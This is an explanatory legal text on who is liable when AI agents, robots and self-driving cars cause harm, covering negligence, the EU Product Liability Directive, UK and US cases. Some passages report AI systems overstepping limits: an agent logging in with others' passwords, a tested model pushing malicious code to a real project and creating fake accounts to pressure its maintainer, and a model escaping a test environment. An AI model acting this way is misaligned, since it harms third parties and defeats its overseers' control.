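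The formula is more precise than courtroom practice. American juries usually apply a reasonable-person standard, weighing the likelihood of harm, its severity and the available precautions without doing the multiplication. English judges weigh much the same factors.

### Causation and recoverable loss

The customer must next show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. This is easy if the missing precaution would have made the harmful act impossible. For example, if the wholesaler's software had blocked logins to unfamiliar systems, the agent could not have entered the customer's accounts.

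Causation is much harder to prove if the missing precaution would only have made the harmful act less likely, because the same agent with the same task may do different things on different runs. Suppose an expert shows that more careful training would have cut such logins from six runs in ten to three in ten. The training would then have prevented half of them, but a civil claimant has to show a chance of more than half that it would have prevented the one at issue. Claimants will therefore do better to complain about missing barriers than about poor training, even where the training was the bigger failure.

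Foreseeability comes up again at the later stages, but less strictly. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Both were careless, though one will pay far more. Similarly, the wholesaler does not escape liability just because the harm was a corrupted ledger rather than the misdirected email it expected.

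If the ledger does not count as damaged property, the loss is purely financial, and the customer may recover nothing in negligence. American courts have disagreed about whether corrupted data counts, mostly in insurance cases. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a person would in committing a serious wrong. A model that logs in with someone else's password would be a good candidate for this extension.

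The customer also sent that password by email. English courts can reduce damages for the victim's own fault, but the Taskforce, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, says this "can reduce but not extinguish liability for harm".

### The UK legal statement

The Taskforce's Legal Statement, published on 7 July 2026, goes through these steps for England and Wales in about 130 pages. It defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". This wording is meant to capture an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited user control. The definition does not depend on how the system is built, so it would cover both the robot and the invoice agent.

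The wholesaler is not vicariously liable for its agent's act because, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, the agent has no liability of its own to pass on. The final Statement adds a partial substitute that was not in the draft, the non-delegable duty. Some organisations owe this duty, which means they remain responsible for protecting someone even if they give the work to others. Hospitals owe it to patients and employers owe it to staff. An NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool cannot avoid responsibility to an injured patient by blaming the developer, though it can ask the developer to contribute to the damages.

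Accounts of the Statement leave some doubt about how far this goes. A&O Shearman writes that the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it took all reasonable steps. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), as making an organisation liable for its contractor's negligence. On that reading, the patient might still lose if both the trust and the developer had been careful. Such duties are rare, and the wholesaler almost certainly owes none to its customer.

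The Statement relies on methods that English courts already use to decide causation. If evidence is missing because the defendant failed to keep records that it should have kept, the court can interpret the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere cites *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010) for this. This approach might count against a wholesaler that let its agent work without a log. Experts can also run experiments, for example by repeating the task with different inputs or guardrails.

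If science cannot establish what caused the harm, the court may relax the test for causation. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers with a cancer caused by asbestos could not prove which employer's dust had caused it, and the House of Lords accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied the relaxed test outside personal injury, so it may not help the customer.

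Another rule lets a court hold several wrongdoers liable for contributing materially to the same damage. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report the Statement's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, that carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. If it takes both plants to cross the threshold, each already meets the ordinary test, because the harm would not have happened without it. The rule matters more with three plants where any two would have been enough. No single plant's waste was then necessary for the harm, but the court can still hold all three liable.

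The Statement also considers whether the agent's own decision breaks the link between the company and the harm. When a criminal stabs someone, the criminal's choice usually relieves the knife maker of liability, and the Statement says AI developers will mostly escape liability for misuse in the same way. For autonomous acts, it instead compares the system to a child, whose deliberate act usually does not relieve a careless adult of liability. It concludes that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Even so, the claimant still has to prove a duty and a breach. According to A&O Shearman, the Statement concedes that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further.

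The UKJT's legal statement on liability for AI harms concludes overall that English law can largely cope without a special AI regime. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the consultation had raised two possible "liability gaps": harm from a system that someone deployed with reasonable care, and cases where nobody can prove causation. He considers the causation gap more theoretical than real. The first gap is harder to dismiss. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Statement as saying that, without fault and outside the narrow rules on defective products, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means the victim bears it.

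The conclusion is also narrower than it seems. Whittaker lists the exclusions as economic torts, competition, intellectual property, data protection, the use of AI by public authorities, and the formation of contracts by AI. The customer's lawyers would want advice on at least two of these. The Statement does not bind courts, and English courts do not appear to have applied negligence to an AI failure yet. Judges will probably still take it seriously. Whittaker says that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements, and 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published* names two other senior judges who sit on the Taskforce with its chairman, Sir Geoffrey Vos.

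### Acting on someone's behalf in American law

American law has many rules about agents, but it defines an agent as a person or company that acts for another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This works well for contracts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a binding contract that no person has reviewed. If the wholesaler's software orders nine hundred printers, the wholesaler may have to pay for them.

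Treating a software agent as an instrument works less well when the agent breaks into a system. An employer is liable for an employee's wrong, but an instrument cannot commit a wrong, so the claimant must again look for a person who was careless.

Companies have had little success in disowning what their software says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to apply before flying. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The case is famous for the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but this was the tribunal's summary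 of the airline's position, which it called remarkable. The ruling binds no other court, and a statement on a company's own website is easier to attribute to the company than a break-in by its software.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software helped reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. American discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday, rather than its software, was the employers' agent because they had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025, the judge allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

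California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant had yet succeeded with this argument and cited *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt.

The customer would still have to prove duty, breach, causation and loss. Business groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved, and the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records a September amendment on this point. The version now in the California Civil Code lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The wholesaler therefore cannot argue that the agent, not the company, caused the harm, but it can argue that nobody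 could have foreseen what the agent would do. A good lawyer will recast the first argument as the second, so the law will mostly help claimants against companies that have no other defence.

### Whether fault is the right test

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo adds that liability for negligence can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

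Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, thinks fault can be proved without examining a system's inner workings. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. Courts have long reasoned this way about barrels that fall out of warehouse windows. The inference is strongest when the system does something everyone agrees a properly run system would never do, such as running a red light or, probably, logging in with a stranger's password. It is weaker when the decision is bad but arguable, such as chasing the wrong invoice. Ramakrishnan would make a similar idea a rule. A claimant could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model's conduct closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect.

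Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. In the test-environment example, even the most expensive precaution left a 0.5% chance of a $30 million loss. A developer that took that precaution would owe the victim nothing. Across two hundred such programmes, one victim on average would bear that loss alone, while the developers kept the benefits of testing. An essay in Noema adds that courts hearing negligence claims will probably look at how carefully a company built a system and not at whether building it was reasonable. The essay favours strict liability, which already applies to people who keep tigers. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees remaining gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

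In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI programs by objective standards. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and AI programs have no intentions that a court could examine. If the law still required intent, a company could reduce its legal risk by replacing an employee with software. Under their proposal, a court would either treat the program as intending the foreseeable results of its acts or ask whether it behaved reasonably, and the people and companies that built or used it would be liable.

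This would suit an Australian case that Axios describes. A man wanted a place in a full exercise class, and his AI agent reportedly broke into the booking system and gave him another person's place. He may have wanted only to attend the class, but no reasonable assistant would have done that. Reasonableness is harder to judge when a machine makes fewer mistakes than people but stranger ones. Delivery robots might injure a tenth as many pedestrians as human couriers do, yet one might hit a pensioner whom any courier would have seen. The robots would still be careful on average, but she would want the court to apply the human standard, by which this one was careless.

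### Agents that interact

In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher one reached $23.7 million before someone intervened. These were simple programs and nobody bought the book, but agents would raise the same legal problem, which is that either rule would have been harmless next to an ordinary competitor.

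Suppose the customer also has an agent that handles suppliers' queries. The wholesaler's agent asks it for proof that the invoices arrived. The customer's agent opens an account for the wholesaler's agent, and the bank's fraud agent detects an unusual login and freezes the payroll. Forty employees cannot pay their rent. The rule about the waste plants would help them if all three companies had been careless. But if each company tested its own agent properly, none of them breached a duty, and the rule does not apply. The employees' best argument is that testing an agent alone is inadequate if it will routinely deal with other agents, and this argument will get stronger as such accidents become familiar.

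Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a similar problem within one system. A user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave only a general and lawful instruction, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts draw a graph of the people and AI systems involved. Courts would then examine each system's goals, what it could predict and its safeguards, as evidence about the people who designed and used each system. This could help a court divide responsibility between careless companies, but it cannot support a claim for carelessness if nobody was careless.

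### A model run by an outside evaluator

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled and safeguards against hacking disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says that no harm resulted. A negligence claim requires damage, so none would arise here, but similar conduct could harm another maintainer.

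The operator was the Institute, which controlled the internet connection and could have cut it. A claim against it would be awkward, partly because the Taskforce's Statement does not cover public authorities. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government for negligence, but mainly by making it liable for wrongs its officials commit. The model does not count as an official, so the maintainer would have to show that an official was careless.

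Anthropic built the model but was not running it. It could hardly call the use unforeseeable, because finding out what a model can do without its safeguards is an ordinary purpose of such a test. It could argue that it reasonably relied on a specialist government body to contain the model. That defence would be weaker if Anthropic knew the test would run with an open connection. A contract between the two might decide who finally pays, but it could not remove the maintainer's claim against either.

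In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer could not sue for deceit on that basis because, as Freshfields explains, the developer or user must have intended the false statement or been reckless about its truth.

The Institute also replayed the scenario, the sort of experiment the Taskforce's lawyers recommend for proving causation. Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. A maintainer who complained that the evaluators should have given this warning would probably lose, because the warning would have made no difference. A complaint about the open internet connection would not fail for that reason.

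## Claims for defective products

If a supermarket's delivery robot breaks a pensioner's hip, but the supermarket and the robot's maker both took reasonable care, she cannot recover damages in negligence. A product liability claim might still succeed, because she would have to prove that the robot was defective, not that anyone was careless.

Suppose she lives in Germany and the robot is new. Her claim would come under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Products that reach the market earlier stay under the old rules, even if they injure someone in 2030.

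### Software as a product

The Directive's definition of a product includes software, which settles an earlier dispute among lawyers. The definition covers software that customers buy inside a machine, download or use over the internet. The robot is therefore a product, its navigation software is a component, and the wholesaler's invoice agent is a product in its own right.

Information still does not count as a product, which makes it unclear how the rules apply to software that gives advice. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a reader followed an Austrian newspaper's advice to treat pain with grated horseradish. The column said to leave it on for hours when it should have said minutes, and her skin reacted badly. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the user's lawyer would argue that the software had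 malfunctioned and the developer would argue that the harm came from information, and either could find support in the Directive.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only human beings have a right to compensation. An insurer that has paid a victim's hospital bills can take over the claim, and an organisation can sue for a group of victims where the law allows it. The Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. The old €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). National law cannot cap total compensation, but it decides whether victims also receive money for pain and suffering.

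Professional losses are mostly excluded, though the rule for data is stricter than the rule for objects. If a defective program ruins a laptop on which a freelance photographer keeps both client work and family pictures, she can claim for the laptop because she does not use it only for work. She can also claim for lost family pictures, but not for client files or for any family picture she also uses in her advertising. If she can restore the files from a free backup, she probably cannot claim for their loss.

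Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not support a claim on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the Directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for injuries, but not for purely financial loss.

The wholesaler's customer has no claim, because it is a company and its ledger is professional data. A baker who ran her business alone would also have no claim for a corrupted ledger, although she is an individual, because her ledger is professional data too.

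### What makes a product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the general public can rightly expect. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, other products likely to be connected to it, and safety rules. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse by children or by a user whose concentration lapses. A warning label does not make an otherwise unsafe product safe.

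The court must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble to the European Union text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The robot's maker should therefore remain liable even if it argues that nobody programmed the robot to drive through gardens. This comes close to resolving the case of Matthias's robot dog, because the manufacturer has to pay even for behaviour it could not control.

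The preamble guides judges but does not bind them, so the pensioner still has to show that the robot was less safe than people can expect. She probably can, because it left the pavement and knocked her down in her own garden. This would be harder to show if the robot had made an odd mistake on a pavement and was safer overall than human couriers. The Directive does not specify whether a court should compare the robot with a human courier, other robots or an ideal machine.

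Security flaws and missing updates can also make a product defective. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. The Directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that fails to do so can be liable for the resulting damage.

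Suppose that the maker issues an update in March to keep its robots out of gardens, the supermarket does not install it, and the accident happens in April. The maker is not liable for failing to supply an update, since it supplied one. The pensioner would have to argue that the robot was already defective when the supermarket bought it, but a later improvement does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

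### Who has to pay

A pensioner harmed by a robot would normally sue its manufacturer. If a faulty navigation program made the robot defective, the program's developer is liable as well, and she can claim the full amount from either of them. The same rule applies to a laboratory whose general-purpose model runs inside the robot. The laboratory can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the robot's design or in the instructions the manufacturer gave the laboratory. No contract between these companies can reduce what they owe her.

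If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists, she can sue the company that stores and dispatches the product. A distributor is liable only if she cannot identify any of these businesses in the EU, asks the distributor for a name, and gets no answer within a month. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

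The supermarket is not on this list, because it only uses the robot. However, a company also counts as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name on a product. If the robot carries only the supermarket's logo, the pensioner could argue that this rule applies, though the supermarket could reply that nobody would take it for a robot manufacturer. A business that substantially modifies a product and supplies it again can also become its manufacturer.

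### Getting evidence and proving the case

Courts in much of continental Europe have traditionally had limited power to make a defendant hand over documents. Under the Directive, once the pensioner has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. It can also require the manufacturer to provide a readable explanation instead of a year of raw sensor data.

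These rules do not apply to third parties, so national law decides whether a claimant can get logs from a cloud company that is not a defendant. National courts may also differ on what a defendant has to produce. Denmark's draft law lets a court order a company to compile new documents from information it already has, while Finland's does not and also rules out fines for refusing (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*).

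A refusal can still lose the manufacturer the case, because it leads to one of several presumptions in the claimant's favour.

| What the pensioner shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence after a court order | The robot was defective |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The robot was defective |
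| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | The robot was defective |
| The robot was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of injury | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of these she has shown to be likely |

The safety rules in the second row include legal duties to keep logs. If the law requires a machine to record its own operation and the machine cannot do so, the missing record counts in the claimant's favor.

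The last row will probably matter most for AI. The pensioner has to argue that proving a defect is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the model works. She then has to show only that a defect is likely. If her expert puts the chance that the robot's route-learning was defective at 60%, a court that normally demands a high degree of probability might reject that as proof but accept it as "likely". The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption with its own evidence.

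Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of the member states by the law firm Reed Smith. The lower threshold may not survive a legal challenge, because the Directive generally forbids national rules that are more or less favourable to claimants than its own.

### Defences and deadlines

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect resulted from complying with the law, or that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The second defence, called the "development risk" defence, depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the particular company knew. The relevant period includes the time when the manufacturer can still update the product. Researchers have long known that learning systems find unwanted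 shortcuts, so the robot's maker would struggle to argue that this one was undiscoverable. The defence is more plausible for a fault hidden in a model's parameters that no existing test could have found.

Member states may keep existing exceptions to this defence. Finland does not allow it at all. Germany does, except for genetically engineered products.

The pensioner has three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. Her right also expires ten years after the robot reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Ordinary updates do not restart the ten years, even though the robot's software may change every week. If a robot sold in January 2027 receives a faulty update in late 2036 and hits someone in February 2037, the victim is too late to sue, unless the update was a substantial modification.

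### Which countries are ready

The EU directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Januschewsky adds that the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, and that Austria's government had not introduced a bill by 4 December.

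A claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the pensioner would have to rely on the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows. She might also sue the state for the delay.

Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps its 1987 statute.

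### A break-in by an unreleased model

If, in 2027, a developer's unreleased model got out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did, and wrecked the servers of a hosting company in Munich, the company would have no claim under the Directive, because only human beings can claim. The Directive also doesn't cover servers and data used for professional purposes, as the company's are. Much of the company's loss, such as lost customers, would be purely financial, which the Directive doesn't cover either.

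People who kept private files on those servers would have a slightly stronger claim if the attack destroyed the files rather than just copying them. But the developer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the model on the market or put it into service. Putting into service means a first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, so a test in California does not qualify. If the test took place in Paris, the victims could argue that a company testing its next product is already using it commercially, and that the Directive treats someone who makes a product for their own use as a manufacturer. The developer would reply that testing a product comes before using it, and the Directive's text supports either reading.

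The victims might have a stronger claim against the hosting company. Its service is also software, and if the model got in through a vulnerability that made the service less safe than the public can expect, the company is liable for their lost files. The attacker's part in the damage does not reduce the company's liability to them. The hosting company could therefore have to compensate its users under the Directive without being able to recover its own losses from the developer.

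### Free and open-source software

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a route-planning program is therefore not liable under it. If a manufacturer builds the program into a robot and the program fails, the manufacturer is liable.

A supplier acts commercially if it charges for the software, or if it takes users' personal data in exchange and uses the data for anything beyond improving security or compatibility. Januschewsky suspects that a free tool on a company's website would also count as commercial.

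Open-weight models fit this exception badly. The preamble describes software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, change and pass on. Many companies publish a model's parameters but keep the training code private, or use a licence that forbids some uses. They may also give the model away to attract customers for paid services. A non-commercial university project that publishes everything has a much better claim to the exception.

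### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive leaves claims for carelessness to national law. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make those claims easier to prove. It would have followed national rules on who could sue and for which losses, so it could have helped companies too.

Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

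Under the other main provision, the court would have presumed that the defendant's breach of duty had influenced the AI system's output if this was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that the output had caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the court considered the link between breach and output excessively difficult to prove.

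This presumption would have helped the wholesaler's customer with a complaint about poor training, which would probably fail under the ordinary causation test. The developer would have had to prove that the poor training made no difference. The customer would still have had to establish a duty of care and a recoverable loss, and its negligence claim was also weak on both points.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Opponents had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected strongly to the withdrawal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), another member, Brando Benifei, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports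 that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

### Product claims in the United States

American law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect means one item differs from its intended design, like a cracked bottle. This is uncommon in software, where copies are normally identical. A design defect affects every item. In many states the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and courts weigh costs against benefits much as they do in negligence. Some states instead, or also, consider what an ordinary consumer would expect. The third kind is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

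If the pensioner lived in Ohio, she could propose an alternative design in which a digital map keeps the robot out of private gardens. The map would add forty seconds to some deliveries, which a jury would be unlikely to find excessive. Timing would be a harder problem, because the defect usually has to exist at the time of sale and the robot learned its routes through gardens later. She would have to argue that a robot free to learn such routes was already defective when it was sold.

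Nobody seriously disputes that a robot is a product, but American courts disagree about whether software on its own is one. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), another influential summary of the case law, defines a product as tangible personal property. It also lets courts include other things that are distributed and used in a similar enough way.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers sued a publisher after relying on its reference book and needing liver transplants. They lost their product liability claim because the court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a risk-scoring algorithm that New Jersey courts used to help decide whom to release before trial. She alleged that a man released under this system had murdered her son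 days later. A federal appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product under the state's product liability law.

The best-known AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as poor age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. EU law makes a similar distinction between software and information. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component.

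The ruling decided only that the case could continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the ruling. Other families have brought design-defect claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT, and higher courts may consider the issue in those cases.

The wholesaler's customer would do slightly better in the United States than in the EU, because American companies can bring product claims for damaged property, though generally not for purely financial loss. The customer's case would therefore again depend on whether a corrupted ledger is damaged property.

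### Benavides v. Tesla

One American case about software that was partly driving a car has reached a verdict. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steered and controlled the speed while the driver was supposed to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran past a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

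Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design and failure to warn. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure they were paying attention. Tesla blamed McGee, who was overriding the automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. McGee admitted fault but said he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. He had already settled with the claimants.

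The claimants nearly did not get some of the most important evidence. The car had sent Tesla a record of the crash, but Tesla told them that it did not have the data. A specialist they hired recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer and showed that Tesla had received the record. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. The claimants used the recovered data to show the jury what the system had detected before impact. Victims who could not afford such a specialist would have had to accept Tesla's denial.

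On 1 August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It assessed the claimants' losses at $129 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensatory damages for all losses | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share of these | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
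| Total owed by Tesla | $242.57 million |

Punitive damages therefore make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. Without them, Tesla would have owed about $43 million, because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the compensation. Under the EU Directive, Tesla would have owed the two bystanders full compensation despite McGee's fault, though it could have tried to recover part of it from McGee. The Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

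The two sides also disagreed about how much Tesla owed in total. Before the trial, they had agreed to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla applied this cap to its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and its total bill to about $170 million. The claimants applied it to the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million and leaves the jury's punitive award unchanged.

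In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal. Its appeal goes to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which can reduce the punitive damages or send the case back for another trial.

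## Authorising and supervising self-driving vehicles, drones and robots

Six years after George McGee's crash in Florida, a jury divided responsibility for it between him and Tesla. Regulators can settle part of this question in advance by keeping a machine off the road until a company has agreed to accept responsibility for it. Great Britain has a detailed scheme of this kind for self-driving vehicles, though most of it is not yet in force. Drone rules apply mainly to whoever flies the drone, while robot rules apply mainly to the manufacturer.

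### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise vehicles that can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling them or watching the road. An authorisation covers particular places and conditions, so a car might have permission to drive itself on motorways but not in a city centre.

Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle fit to drive itself. This will probably be the manufacturer or the software developer. The company must be competent and have a good reputation and sound finances. Its name goes into a public register, so a victim does not have to work out which of several businesses is responsible.

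The Act aims for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the detailed safety principles, proposes requiring that level and no higher. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Some respondents to an earlier consultation wanted a higher standard, but companies objected that nobody had defined one or could measure it. The government also cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles.

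The draft principles describe behaviour that an examiner can check before a car goes into service, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. They do not set a maximum crash rate. A car could pass this check and still make mistakes that no human driver would make, so the government also has to publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform.

If someone sits in the driver's seat while the car drives itself, that person is the "user-in-charge" and is not guilty of offences arising from how the car drives, such as running a red light, even if they were reading at the time. The immunity ends if the car has asked the user to take over and the time allowed has run out. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a user who tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it has no permission to. It also doesn't cover the user's own condition, so a drunk user can still commit an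 offence. McGee could not have relied on a rule like this, because Autopilot required him to watch the road.

A car with nobody in charge needs a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the examples of dealing with breakdowns and keeping the vehicle roadworthy.

### One crash under the British scheme

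Suppose that in 2028 a nurse is answering emails in the driver's seat while her authorised self-driving car drives her home. At dusk the car fails to recognise a cyclist and hits him, fracturing his pelvis. His losses come to £80,000.

The cyclist claims from the nurse's motor insurer. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer is liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The cyclist does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. If he was riding without lights and a court would hold him one quarter responsible, he gets £60,000.

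The insurer can then recover this money from anyone who would have been liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer if a software fault made the car defective. The insurer still has to prove its case, but it can pay for engineers and wait a long time for the outcome, and the cyclist already has his money. If the car was not defective and everyone took reasonable care, the insurer bears the loss, which would have fallen on the cyclist under ordinary negligence law, and passes it on to motorists through their premiums.

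If the nurse ignored a software update that she knew was essential for safety, the insurer must still pay the cyclist, but her policy may allow it to recover the money from her. If she was hurt as well, the policy can exclude her own claim.

The transport secretary can act separately against the company behind the car. The Act treats the collision as a traffic infraction if a human who drove that way would have committed an offence. The company may then have to correct the fault, pay a penalty or compensate road users. A single infraction is also enough to suspend or withdraw the authorisation, which may cover every car of that type. The transport secretary can also suspend it on suspicion while investigating.

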